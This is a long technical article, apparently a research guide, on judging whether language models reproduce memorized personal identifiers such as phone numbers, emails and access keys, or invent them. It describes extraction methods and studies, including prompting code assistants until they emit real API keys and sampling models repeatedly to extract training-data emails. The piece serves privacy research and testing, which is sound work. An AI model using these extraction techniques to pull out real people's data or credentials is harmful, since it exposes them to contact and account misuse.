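A hit in the stand-in proves only that the string was in text that someone collected, mostly from the public web. Inferring that OpenAI trained on the same page is usually reasonable for text that many sites repeat, since models are more likely to memorize such text and the stand-in is likely to contain at least one copy. But this inference can be wrong, because developers filter their data. Google DeepMind, for example, removed "certain personal information" before training Gemma 4.

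If the same page is still online and the assistant can search the web, a hit also doesn't show whether the assistant remembered the identifier or copied it from the page. This is the problem with Novak's old phone number.

### What a failed search shows

The 420 or so outputs without a confirmed detail are harder to interpret, because ChatGPT may have invented the details or reproduced them from pages outside the nine terabytes. The stand-in evidently missed a lot. In a separate check, Nasr and colleagues searched Google by hand for each 50-token stretch of 494 outputs and found 150 of the outputs almost word for word on the web. The automatic lookup had found only 70, though part of the gap may be due to the manual search accepting slightly looser matches.

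Suppose the same ratio holds for phone numbers, so that the stand-in contains 47 percent of the numbers a model recalls. Suppose also that an invented number never appears there next to the right name. A tester who starts out thinking that recall and invention are equally likely would then reason as follows after a failed search:

P(recalled | not found) = (0.5 × 0.53) / (0.5 × 0.53 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.35

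The failed search lowers the probability of recall from 50 to 35 percent, while a hit next to the right name would have raised it to nearly 100. The true drop is probably smaller, because the 47 percent was calculated as if the manual search were complete, and Google does not index everything either. Some pages have disappeared, and others were never open to search engines. The Google search that found nothing for Fernando's number has the same weakness.

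Searching a larger stand-in for the training data reveals more memorized text, but the gain is small relative to the text added. Nasr and colleagues estimated that searching a random 200-gigabyte portion of their collection would have revealed slightly under 20 percent of the memorized text they found with the whole collection, and that doubling the collection might add another 20 percent. Content matters too. They found less memorized text using the one-terabyte RefinedWeb than using any of the other three sets, including the Pile, which is less than half its size. All four sets are largely in English, so they would be a poor substitute for the Spanish business directories that might explain Fernando's calls.

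Researchers can search the complete training data of a few models, such as the OLMo models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes. If a search doesn't find the identifier, the model can't have recalled it from training.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading such a collection for every query would take too long, so search tools use a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a given number are then next to each other in the list, and the program finds them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. A trillion positions take about 40 halvings, and doubling the text adds only one more.

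*Infini-gram* (2024) describes such an index over Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and a web collection called C4, with five trillion tokens in total. On RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens, the index counts a string's occurrences in under 20 milliseconds on average. At that speed, looking up 10,000 phone numbers in five spellings each would take about 17 minutes. The index can also retrieve the documents containing the string, so a tester can check whose number it is.

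These indexes take up a lot of space. Nasr and colleagues needed a 45-terabyte suffix array for their nine terabytes of text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed structure called an FM-index, which takes up only 44 percent as much space as the text. It indexes about 46 terabytes of text, including the Pile and three web crawls from early 2025. Counting a string of up to ten characters takes at most 0.4 seconds, and retrieving a short snippet takes up to two seconds. Because the index works on raw bytes, not tokens, a tester can search for any fragment of a phone number, such as the last seven digits, without worrying about how a tokenizer would have divided it.

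Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers wrote in *InfiniSearch* (November 2026) that the infini-gram service was the only public search index of this size they knew of, though Xu and colleagues had also released a web interface for theirs. Infini-gram lets users combine search terms with AND and OR and set a maximum distance between them. Ruckdeschel and colleagues use this to find the two words of a phrase within ten tokens of each other. A tester could do the same with a surname and a phone number, perhaps allowing 50 tokens, to search for the number and check whose it is in one query. The query can include several spellings of the name joined by OR, but the digits must still match exactly.

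*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a whole answer from an OLMo model with the 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data, in about 4.5 seconds on average. The tool highlights passages of the answer that appear verbatim in the training data and shows up to ten source documents for each passage, each initially with 80 tokens of context.

OLMoTrace is convenient for prose but can easily overlook a phone number. It does not allow a period inside a stretch, so it splits numbers that have dots between the groups. It also keeps only the rarest stretches, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer, and measures rarity by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in the training text. Digits are common tokens. If each digit made up 0.5 percent of the training text, a nine-digit number would score about 2 × 10⁻²¹. A phrase of six words that each make up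 one in 10,000 tokens would score 10⁻²⁴, so OLMoTrace would treat the phrase as rarer and keep it first. A tester should search for the number directly in the underlying index rather than rely on the highlighting.

Exact search also fails when the model gets one digit wrong. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with code: OLMoTrace had trouble finding the source of snippets longer than 15 tokens after the variables were renamed, because each new name interrupts the matching stretch. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool for trillion-token collections that tolerates inserted words, deleted words and words with similar meanings. That tolerance is of little use for numbers, since changing a digit in a phone number produces a different person's number rather than a synonym. If only one digit is wrong, however, one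 half of the number is still intact, so the tester can search for each half near the person's name.

Even for OLMo, a match does not prove that the model recalled the identifier, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as the cause of the output.

### Why counts of 50-token runs miss short numbers

When AI companies report how much text their models memorize, they usually count long verbatim runs, with a common threshold of 50 tokens to avoid accidental matches. Nasr and colleagues looked at overlaps between news articles written after the largest public training sets appeared. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also discarded repetitive text such as lists of numbers, a filter that might remove a page from a phone directory.

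Identifiers are much shorter than the threshold. Gemma 4's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a Social Security number with hyphens takes about 11 tokens and a card number with spaces about 19. A version-4 UUID has 36 characters. A model that printed any of these perfectly would still fall well short of the threshold unless it also reproduced the surrounding text word for word.

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google tests its own models for memorization. Testers give the model 50 tokens from a training passage and compare the next 50 tokens it generates with the original. They call the text exactly memorized if all 50 match, and approximately memorized if it matches up to an edit distance of 10 percent, which allows about five wrong tokens.

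This test can miss a recalled number. Suppose the model has a 98 percent chance of getting each token right, independently of the others. It would get a nine-digit number right 83 percent of the time but all 50 tokens right only 36 percent of the time. If it gave a pharmacy's phone number correctly and then wrote different opening hours, the exact test would not count the passage, and the approximate test would count it only if the hours differed by a few tokens.

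The approximate test can also accept a passage with five wrong tokens, all of which may be digits of the phone number. A detector that then searches the passage for personal information would flag the partly invented number, and the report would present it as memorized.

Training a model to behave as a chat assistant can also hide memorized text from this kind of test. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that gpt-3.5-turbo had already reproduced and prompted the same model to complete the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5 percent of them exactly, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the chat format, completed 75 percent. A low score on a chat model is therefore weak evidence that the model has not stored the text.

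### How Google reports personal information in memorized text

In its memorization tests, Google also runs the memorized outputs through Sensitive Data Protection, a Google Cloud service that detects many types of personal data and rates each finding as low, medium or high severity. *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first Gemma models, labels high-severity findings "sensitive" and the rest "personal", and reports some personal but no sensitive data in the memorized text. *Gemma 2* (2024) also reports no high-severity data, and puts lower-severity personal information at 0.00026 percent of memorized data. For Gemma 3, Google counted findings of any severity as personal and found none in the memorized outputs. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports the same result for Google's commercial models, based on more than 700,000 training documents. The Gemma 4 report contains no memorization figures, only a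 statement that Google filtered the data.

The reports that give figures warn of false positives. The detector matches patterns without using context, so it may flag a product code as a phone number, and Google says its figures probably overestimate the amount of personal information. Because the detector tends to flag too much, when it finds nothing, that is good evidence that the memorized passages contained little that looked like an identifier.

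However, the number of memorized passages limits what this can show. If one in 1,000 of the 700,000 documents in the Gemini test led to memorized text, there would be 700 memorized passages. Finding no personal information in them would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 0.4 percent. At the rate reported for Gemma 2, testers would need about 385,000 memorized passages to expect one case. More importantly, the detector is run only on passages that passed the 50-token test, so the warning about overestimates does not apply to short numbers that the test missed. A model could therefore give a user a real phone number in answer to a question about a pharmacy without contradicting any of these reports.

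### Trying a key on the service it opens

Unlike most other identifiers, an access key can be checked by sending it to the service, which either accepts or rejects it. Because most keys are long and random, a model has practically no chance of inventing one that works. An accepted key therefore shows that the model recalled or copied it, even if the tester can't search the training data.

Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish on GitHub, and companies train code-completion tools on such code. In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang and colleagues (2023) built prompts from GitHub files that had contained keys, collected the tools' suggestions and used four filters to remove strings in the wrong format. The first version of the study reported 2,702 plausible keys from GitHub Copilot and 129 from Amazon CodeWhisperer. At least 3.6 percent of the Copilot keys and 5.4 percent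 of the CodeWhisperer keys, or about 97 and 7, also occurred in public GitHub code. Huang and colleagues call these figures a lower bound. A GitHub search can miss keys in code that was removed after a company trained on it.

They tried only three types of key on the live services, all for sandboxes, which are test environments with no real money or customer data. Two keys worked, and both were examples from the documentation of the payments company Stripe, so the tools had recalled or copied real keys that were already public. Reporting only "two valid credentials" would make the result sound much more alarming. Anyone who runs such a test should search the service's documentation for the accepted keys before calling them a leak.

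If a service rejects a key, that is only weak evidence that the model invented it. The key may have expired, its owner may have replaced it, or the service may have canceled it after finding it in public code, as many services now do automatically. Models are most likely to memorize keys that appear in many public files, and these are also the keys most likely to have been canceled, so a model could recall hundreds of real keys, none of which still work.

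The restriction to sandboxes was also sensible for legal and ethical reasons. Trying a stranger's key means logging in to their account, which may be a crime even if the tester only wants to know whether the key works. Many services have a harmless request that returns just the account's name, but sending it still uses someone else's access without permission. It is safer to send the suspect keys to the company that issues such keys, which can check its records and cancel any that are real.

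### Checking phone and identity numbers

A tester can check a phone number by calling it, but the call disturbs the owner, as misdirected customers disturbed Fernando. The call also shows only who has the number now. Phone companies reassign numbers, so a stranger may answer even if the model correctly reproduced the previous owner's number from an old page.

Identity numbers are harder to check. The US Social Security Administration runs a service that tells companies whether a name, birth date and number match, but only with the holder's consent. It runs another for employers, who may use it only to report wages. Neither is open to a researcher checking numbers from a chatbot. India's Aadhaar authority, by contrast, has offered a public web page that confirms whether a number exists and shows the holder's age band, gender, state and the last three digits of their mobile number.

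Confirmation from a register is stronger evidence of recall for India's Aadhaar numbers than for US Social Security numbers, because a much smaller share of possible Aadhaar numbers is in use. If recalled numbers are still in use, confirmation multiplies the odds of recall by about 55 for an Aadhaar number, but only by 1.6 for a Social Security number. Confirming that the number belongs to the person named next to it would be far stronger evidence, but the tester would have to submit the name too.

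The check also reveals personal data. If a tester submitted 10,000 random valid Social Security numbers, about 6,200 would belong to someone, and the tester would learn which ones. A successful check on the Indian page shows the tester a stranger's gender and home state, which the model may never have memorized. Even a web search sends the number to the search company, and a public corpus index can lead to the page where it appeared. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make personal information in training data easier to find. Testers who run an index on their own machines at least avoid sending the numbers to others.

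Converting the numbers into scrambled codes, known as hashes, before sending them does not solve the problem. There are only 889 million valid Social Security numbers, so an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and match each hash to its number. Some cryptographic methods let two parties compare lists without revealing the entries they don't share, but the organization that holds the register would have to take part.

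The easiest approach is to work with volunteers who already know the right answer. Novak recognized the old phone number in ChatGPT's answer without a register. Researchers can recruit volunteers to ask the model about themselves and report whether the number is correct, without revealing the number itself. Such a study would be much smaller than a search of 10,000 records, but each correct answer would match a number to a named person, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

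## Asking the model many times

Someone who cannot search the training text or a register can still ask the model the same question repeatedly. A model that has memorized a number should keep giving it, while the answers of a model that has stored nothing should vary because many numbers are possible. The tester asks in several wordings, such as "What is this optician's phone number?" and "How do I call this optician?", and counts how often each number appears. If the same number appears across wordings, it probably depends on the optician rather than on one familiar sentence.

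Each repeat of the question needs a new conversation. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro tends to move away from numbers it has just given when it can see its earlier answers, so repeating the question in one conversation could hide a number the model would otherwise keep giving. The temperature also has to be above its lowest setting, because at that setting the model repeats almost any number every time, whether memorized or invented.

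### How often a memorized number should appear

Developers usually test memorization with a single try, as in the Google reports, and have the software always take the most likely next token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, instead calculate the chance that a passage appears at least once in *n* tries with ordinary random sampling. If *p* is the chance in one try, all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

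P(at least once in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To reach a desired probability *q*, the tester needs at least log(1 − *q*) / log(1 − *p*) tries.

In one of their examples, Pythia 12B, a small open model, had to reproduce 50 tokens from its training data. Taking the most likely token each time worked for the first 36. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so the output no longer matched the training data from that point. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2 percent chance of producing the whole passage on each try. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 0.838⁶, or 65 percent, in six tries and 95 percent in 17.

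The same formula tells a tester how many times to ask for a phone number.

| Chance of the number in one answer | Chance of seeing it in 50 answers | Answers needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2 percent, as in the Pythia example | 99.99 percent | 17 |
| 2 percent | 64 percent | 149 |
| 1 in 512 (nine digits, each with probability 0.5) | 9 percent | 1,533 |
| 1 in 10 million (blind guess at seven digits) | 0.0005 percent | about 30 million |

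In the third row, the model gives each correct digit five times the probability of a blind guess, but a tester who asks 50 times will probably never see the number.

Anyone with the model's weights can calculate *p* directly by multiplying the token probabilities, without repeated sampling. Hayes and colleagues checked this calculation on 250 passages by generating 1,000 samples for each, and the two methods agreed. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains how to calculate *p* in a similar way for models that do not write from left to right.

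The number of tries greatly affects the results. Hayes and colleagues took 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B and found that the single-try method extracted 1.3 percent of them. With enough random samples, the figure rose to 9.04 percent. They also tested phone numbers repeated in the training data, using the text before each number as the prompt. For numbers with more repetitions, extraction was more common and the gap between one try and many was wider.

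With enough tries, a model might also produce the right text by luck. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same calculation on 10,000 emails that were not in the training data. Even with 500,000 tries, only 0.3 percent of these had a 90 percent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 percent of the training emails. This suggests that a model rarely produces a 50-token passage by luck, but the result doesn't carry over to phone numbers, because a model that guesses seven digits at random has a 4.9 percent chance of producing any particular number within 500,000 tries.

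### Invented numbers come back too

Invented answers often repeat, although the test assumes they vary. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for a random number, making 100 separate calls for each combination of three ranges, seven languages and six temperatures (75,600 calls in total). For a number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 answered 7 about 80 percent of the time. The models almost never answered 1, although it is the most common leading digit in ordinary data. Coronado-Blázquez concludes that they reproduce the numbers people choose when asked for a random one, rather than simply the most frequent numbers in text.

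The habits also depended on language. At the highest temperature, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 every time in English, but 54 percent of the time in Spanish and 34 percent in Japanese. So a number may still be a habit even if it becomes rarer when the tester translates the question.

Newer models have the same problem. Gu and colleagues sent 1,024 separate requests for each task to models from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. The models again favored 7 and 42, and statistical tests decisively rejected an even spread. Raising the temperature did not fix this, even when it was high enough to make many answers unusable.

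Much of the habit may come from the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. When Gu and colleagues asked a reasoning version of OLMo 3 for a random digit without letting it reason first, it gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 percent. Its base model gave each digit a probability between 6 and 14 percent. A tester who can use a base model might therefore run into fewer such habits, though the comparison covers only single digits.

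Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. With 1,000 separate calls per distribution, ten of the models failed on all 15 and the other passed on one. When the models listed 1,000 numbers in a single answer, the best one passed on 40 percent of the distributions. A sample of 1,000 can reveal small deviations from the target distribution, so a model that fails doesn't necessarily keep repeating itself. But some models did repeat themselves. When Zhao and colleagues asked for descriptions of people in coats, split equally among seven colors, Llama 3.3 made 96 percent of the coats green.

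A whole phone number will keep recurring only if each digit makes the next one highly predictable. A preference for certain digits is not enough. If a model produced its most likely digit half the time at each of nine positions, independently, the most likely number would appear in only one answer in 512.

This does happen with passwords. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security firm Irregular describes asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 fresh conversations. It got only 30 different passwords, and one 16-character string came back 18 times. A random password of that length, drawn from 70 possible characters, would have about 98 bits of randomness, so a repeat within 50 tries would be practically impossible. Irregular used a temperature of 0.7. At 1.0, the highest setting available for Claude, the same password still came up twice in ten tries.

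GPT-5.2's passwords varied more, though nearly all began with the letter "v". Irregular used the token probabilities to estimate that one of them had about 20 bits of randomness instead of the expected 120. How much the passwords vary evidently differs between models, and newer models may behave differently again.

One 16-character password appeared in 36 percent of the model's answers. Most of the other passwords were slight variations on a few patterns, so the repetition is better explained by a habit of generating similar strings than by memorization, though the output cannot rule out memorization. A tester who knew only the 36 percent figure might well conclude that the model had memorized somebody's password.

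### When several models agree

Getting the same number from models made by different companies may not be better evidence of a record behind it, because different models can invent the same identifier. This happens with software package names, which programmers use to install shared code from public registries. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 programming answers from five models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and checked the package names against the live registries. There were 104 invented names that all five models had produced.

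Package names consist of meaningful words, so several models can invent the same plausible name much more easily than the same nine digits. Still, Churilov cites an earlier study of 16 models in which 81 percent of the invented names each came from only one model. Agreement between models is some evidence of a common source, but that source may be a shared habit of forming names in similar ways rather than a memorized identifier.

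Churilov's corrections also show how hard it is to label a string as invented. An earlier version of the study listed 127 shared inventions, but 26 of these correctly referred to real packages registered under a different name. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed, so the models could have learned those names while the packages still existed. Similarly, a disconnected phone number may look invented when the model has recalled it from an old page.

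Invented strings can also end up on the web. Irregular searched GitHub for fragments typical of Claude's and Gemini's passwords and found dozens of examples in test code and setup instructions. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) documents the same process for people's names. Each family of models repeatedly invents the same people, such as Elena Vasquez and Sarah Chen, who now appear on websites as clinic staff and satisfied customers. A later model may train on such pages and memorize what an earlier model invented.

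### Placeholders

Some strings recur because the model has memorized them, but they are not anyone's secret. When Irregular asked Google's image model, Nano Banana Pro, for a picture of a sticky note with a secure password on it, the model tended to write the sample password from a well-known xkcd comic about password strength. When Irregular asked it to choose a random password for the note, it usually produced one in Gemini's normal style.

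Phone numbers have placeholders too, such as the 555 that often follows the area code in American films. In one of Coronado-Blázquez's tests, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included an invented phone number of its own, with 555 as the area code, as a possible basis for its random number. A tester who counts only repetitions could mistake a placeholder for a privacy leak.

Most placeholders are easy to recognize because the model gives them no matter whom the question is about. Placeholders specific to one company, like the sample keys in Stripe's documentation, are harder to recognize because a model would probably not give them when asked about other companies.

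### Asking about people who do not exist

A better test adds questions about invented people or businesses, which cannot have a number in the training data. If the model repeatedly gives the same number for them too, it tends to produce that number regardless of who is named. Repeating the number only for its true owner is evidence of recall.

Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, used this kind of comparison on eight models. They asked about 50 personal facts, each in up to five wordings, for 100 famous people and 100 nonexistent people with names made by recombining real ones. They measured how strongly the answers concentrated on a single value. Staufer and Morehouse (2026) describe the method more fully in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* and also describe subtracting a baseline for a generic subject, such as "this person".

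Answers about famous people were clearly more concentrated overall, but the models gave some default answers with high confidence, especially for the nonexistent people. For phone numbers, the default was "+1", the country code of the United States and Canada. Only Ministral 8B spread its answers about nonexistent people almost evenly.

The method was designed for answers of one to three words, and its prompts supplied the first two characters, so it shows little about whether models recall complete phone numbers. There is also hardly any evidence about ordinary people. In a survey by Staufer and colleagues, phone numbers were among the items people worried about most, but fewer than 3 percent of the participants who later used the tool tested theirs.

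The invented subjects should resemble the real ones. An invented optician needs a plausible name, a city and a language, and the tester should confirm that no such optician exists. The names should preferably not come from the model, since it may reuse ones it often invents. Staufer and colleagues point out that a name resembling a celebrity's can also lead the model to give facts about the celebrity.

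Both groups need the same model and settings. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for random sequences of two symbols, varying the temperature, hidden instructions and other settings for a total of 237 combinations. They could identify the right combination from 32 answers 77 percent of the time. Because habits are so specific to a setup, a list of them from last month's model, or from the same model in another app, may not apply.

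### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks a model for the phone numbers of 20 real and 20 invented opticians in one city. All phone numbers there start with the same three digits, which leaves six digits to guess and a million possibilities. The tester asks about each optician in five wordings, with ten fresh conversations per wording, which gives 50 answers per optician and 1,000 per group. Four phone numbers stand out among the answers.

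| Number | Answers about real opticians | Answers about invented opticians | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 212 of 1,000, spread over all 20 | 231 of 1,000, spread over all 20 | Habit or placeholder |
| B | 31 of 50 for its true owner, none for the others | None | Recall |
| C | 24 of 50 for one optician who has a different number | None | Unclear |
| D | None | 27 of 50 for one optician | Habit tied to a name |

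Number A would have looked memorized to anyone who asked about only one real optician. The results for the invented group show that it isn't specific to any real optician.

Number D shows that a model can give the same number repeatedly for a business that does not exist, perhaps because something in the name makes certain digits more likely. If the model does this for five of the 20 invented opticians, it should do it for about five of the real ones too, even if it has memorized nothing. Number C could easily be one of these. It might also be an old number or another shop's, which the tester can look up.

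Number B is different because it is correct. Suppose the model printed 12 different numbers for each real optician, or 240 in total. If each had a one in a million chance of being right, the probability of at least one correct number would be about 1 in 4,200. The count of 31 does not make a coincidence less likely, because a model that gives a number high probability will repeat it whether it is right or wrong. The chance of a coincidence depends on how many different numbers the model prints, so a tester who collects 50,000 different numbers for one optician has a 5 percent chance of finding the right one by luck.

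The calculation also depends on how much of the number the model could infer. If opticians in the same district share two more digits and the model has learned this, only 10,000 possibilities remain, and the probability of a chance match somewhere in the real group rises to 2.4 percent. Matching B against the numbers of the 19 other real opticians gives a rough check, since a model that has learned only the local pattern should match those numbers too.

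Businesses are convenient for this test because they publish their numbers, so the tester can check the answers without exposing anyone. It also helps to include a few very well-known numbers. If the model never gives even those, the test probably can't detect recall, and finding nothing for the other opticians is only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized their numbers.

### Where the control can mislead

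If the model has stored a number under the wrong name, it may give that number for many businesses, real and invented, which would make it look just like number A. This could be true of Fernando's number if it once appeared in a general listing. Repeated questions about invented shops would show that the number is not tied to one business, but they couldn't show whether the model had memorized it or just tends to produce those digits. Someone would have to search the training text to find out.

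A model can also output a memorized identifier too rarely for anyone to notice. If a number doesn't appear in any of 50 answers, its true rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence. Refusals make this worse because they leave fewer answers to check. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) reports that Qwen3 Coder refused 96.67 percent of the time when asked for information about named scholars without a search tool. At that rate, asking 50 times would produce only one or two answers.

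With search turned on, the same model never refused, and 8.20 percent of the facts it gave were correct, compared with none without search. Search is a particular problem for the invented-subject test because it creates the pattern that the test treats as recall. The assistant finds the real optician's website and copies the correct number every time, but finds nothing for the invented optician. Testers should therefore use a connection to the model with no search tool, since in a consumer app they often can't be sure search is off.

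## Removing clues from the prompt

A model can also get an identifier right by working it out from information in the prompt. A *prompt clue* is any part of the prompt that makes this possible. If a prompt mentions Ana Ruiz and the domain example.com, ana.ruiz@example.com is a good guess even if the model has never seen the address. If it includes an office's telephone number, 202-555-0142, a reasonable guess for the fax number is 202-555-0143. A date of birth supplies eight of the eighteen characters in a Chinese identity number.

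A tester can check whether the model used a clue by changing only that clue in the prompt. Suppose the telephone number now ends in 0162. If the model gives a fax number ending in 0163, it is counting up from the number in the prompt. If it still gives 0143, it probably recalled the number. Any other answer is ambiguous, because the edit also makes the prompt less like the training text and may disrupt recall.

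### Completing a text, answering from a name and free generation

Researchers test recall with three kinds of prompt. For *verbatim completion*, they give the model the text that came just before the identifier in a training document. For *association*, they write their own prompt containing the owner's name. For *free generation*, they ask for something like a list of phone numbers, without naming anyone.

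Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, distinguished memorization from association. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, on 3,238 email addresses from the published emails of the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile. They left out Enron's own addresses because a model could easily guess them from the pattern first.last@enron.com. The largest model completed 285 addresses (8.8 percent) correctly when given the preceding 200 tokens, but only one when the prompt was "the email address of", a name and "is".

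Adding the correct domain to the prompt raised the score to 11.8 percent, and adding five example addresses from the same domain raised it to 37 percent. But a rule that copied the most common pattern in the examples, such as initial plus surname, scored 46.9 percent without any model. All but 42 of the 285 verbatim completions also followed common name patterns, so the 42 exceptions are better evidence of recall.

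The most successful prompt with only a name imitated the header of a forwarded email, and the model gave 40 correct addresses, or 1.24 percent. Huang and colleagues repeated this test with the same number of addresses that were not in the training data, and the model got 0.19 percent right. Guessing would therefore explain about six of the 40. Bigger models are somewhat better at linking people to their details. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a model with 20 billion parameters predicted about 3 percent of email addresses and 1 percent of phone numbers.

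In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 further on court cases, Enron emails and reviews of health care providers, then had it fill in missing details. One example email greets an unnamed person and praises the homepage johndoe.com. Any competent model would guess the name from the address, so they used GPT-2 without the extra training as a reference model and excluded every detail it could produce. On the court cases, one further-trained version of GPT-2 still filled in 18 percent of the missing names, and it picked the right detail from 100 candidates 70 percent of the time.

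Lukas and colleagues also trained models with differential privacy, a technique that limits the influence of any single record. On the Enron data, these models never printed a real phone number but did print real email addresses that took up just as many tokens. They point out that the addresses typically resemble their owners' names. A model can therefore compose such an address from a name, which it can't do with a phone number.

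### A clue score in 32 languages

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, applied this idea on a much larger scale. They tested three multilingual mGPT models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, in 32 languages. All three had trained on mC4, a public collection of web pages, so the researchers could check what was in the training data. They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers that appeared together on these pages and measured how much of each identifier the prompt already contained:

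clue score = length of the longest string shared by prompt and identifier / length of the identifier

For phone numbers, the score uses only the digits. In the fax example, the prompt contains nine of the number's ten digits in a row, so the score is 0.9. For email addresses, the researchers scored the parts before and after the @ separately, then averaged the two scores, weighted by length.

For verbatim completion, they gave the models the 100 tokens before each identifier. The largest model's results were as follows.

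| | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct completions | 527 (1.08 percent) | 118 (0.23 percent) |
| Mean clue score when correct | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mean clue score when wrong | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The percentages imply roughly 50,000 prompts of each type. When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with a clue score below 0.5, the success rate fell to nearly zero for both types. They inspected the correct phone numbers by hand and found that many followed a fax number or an extension that differed by only one or two digits. Half of the 118 came from French pages, which contained many near-duplicate numbers.

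Association worked even less well. Across six prompt templates, the largest model gave 172 correct email addresses, a rate of 0.06 percent. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses in which the part before the @ was usually the person's name. The model also gave 12 correct phone numbers, all in Russian, where the email address in the prompt already contained the digits.

For free generation, the researchers sampled 20,000 continuations per language for each type of identifier. The largest model generated 140 email addresses (0.29 percent) and 2,074 phone numbers (0.28 percent) that occurred in the training data. Some of the addresses were generic, beginning with "info" or "service".

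The most convincing part of the study is a control with 16,826 samples from outside the training data. The success rate rose with the clue score almost exactly as it did for the training samples. If the model had relied mainly on memory, it should have done better on the training samples. The log-probabilities of the correct strings showed the same pattern, so a high log-probability after a prompt full of clues is not evidence of recall either. The researchers removed email addresses that also appeared in the training data but do not mention doing so for phone numbers, so the control is more informative about email.

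Luo and colleagues also tried eight methods of membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in the training data. On about 24,500 passages in 25 languages, nearly all results were between 0.5 and 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the methods detected on average 0.15 to 0.37 percent of the largest model's training passages, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. Each passage had at least 50 tokens around an email address, so these results are little evidence of whether the methods could detect a phone number on its own.

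### How many free matches chance would produce

The free-generation prompts contained no clues to any particular number, but this does not show that the model recalled the 2,074 phone numbers, because invented numbers also match web pages by coincidence. Under the formula for coincidental matches, the expected share of invented numbers that match is M / V, where M is the number of distinct phone numbers in mC4 and V is the number of valid phone numbers. Luo and colleagues do not report M.

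For US and Canadian numbers, V is about 6.4 billion, because neither the area code nor the three digits after it can start with 0 or 1. If mC4 contained 18 million different numbers from these countries, chance alone would produce a match rate of 0.28 percent. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports about 4 billion phone-number matches in the English part of mC4 and estimates that 66 percent are genuine, which gives 2.6 billion. That figure includes repeats and is probably much too high. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, checked the same detector on the Pile and found that almost none of the phone numbers it flagged were real. Their own estimate for the Pile is about 80 times lower.

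If the mC4 figure is inflated by the same factor, about 33 million genuine occurrences remain. If each number occurs three times on average, there are 11 million distinct numbers, and chance would produce a match rate of 0.17 percent, more than half the observed rate. If the original 2.6 billion is right and each number occurs 20 times on average, chance would produce a rate of 2 percent, seven times the observed rate. Chance could explain most or all of the matches, but the available counts are too poor to tell.

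A proper calculation would need M and V for each country, plus the count of distinct numbers the model printed for that country. Countries differ widely. Danish numbers have eight digits, so 280,000 distinct ones in mC4 would give a chance rate of 0.28 percent. The published rate implies about 740,000 printed numbers in total, but it is unclear whether this includes repeats.

A simpler control would be to shuffle the last four digits among printed numbers from the same area and search mC4 again. This would keep the model's preferences for certain area codes and endings but break up any number it had memorized. If the shuffled numbers also matched 0.28 percent of the time, recall would not be needed to explain the original matches. That would strengthen the study's conclusion that these models rarely reproduce memorized phone numbers.

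Luo and colleagues found no overlap between the free-generation matches and the correct verbatim completions, and they treat this as further evidence that the completions came from clues. This argument is weaker than their others. If mC4 contains 10 million distinct numbers, 2,074 matches drawn uniformly at random would include at least one of the 118 completed numbers only about 2 percent of the time, so the lack of overlap is unsurprising whether or not the model had memorized them.

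### Does the conclusion hold?

The low-clue results are slightly above zero. The largest model's only correct English phone number had a clue score of 0.20, and its only correct Swedish one had 0.33. Even if the model could infer the area code from a city name, 50,000 random guesses at the other seven digits would have only a 0.5 percent chance of producing a correct number. The model probably recalled both numbers, unless the prompts contained them in separate pieces, which the score would not detect.

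Excluding prompts with high clue scores can also hide recall, because a model may have memorized a fax number that happens to resemble the telephone number before it. The test setup made recall harder to detect too, because the software always chose the most likely token and stopped after 15 tokens, which would have cut off long email addresses.

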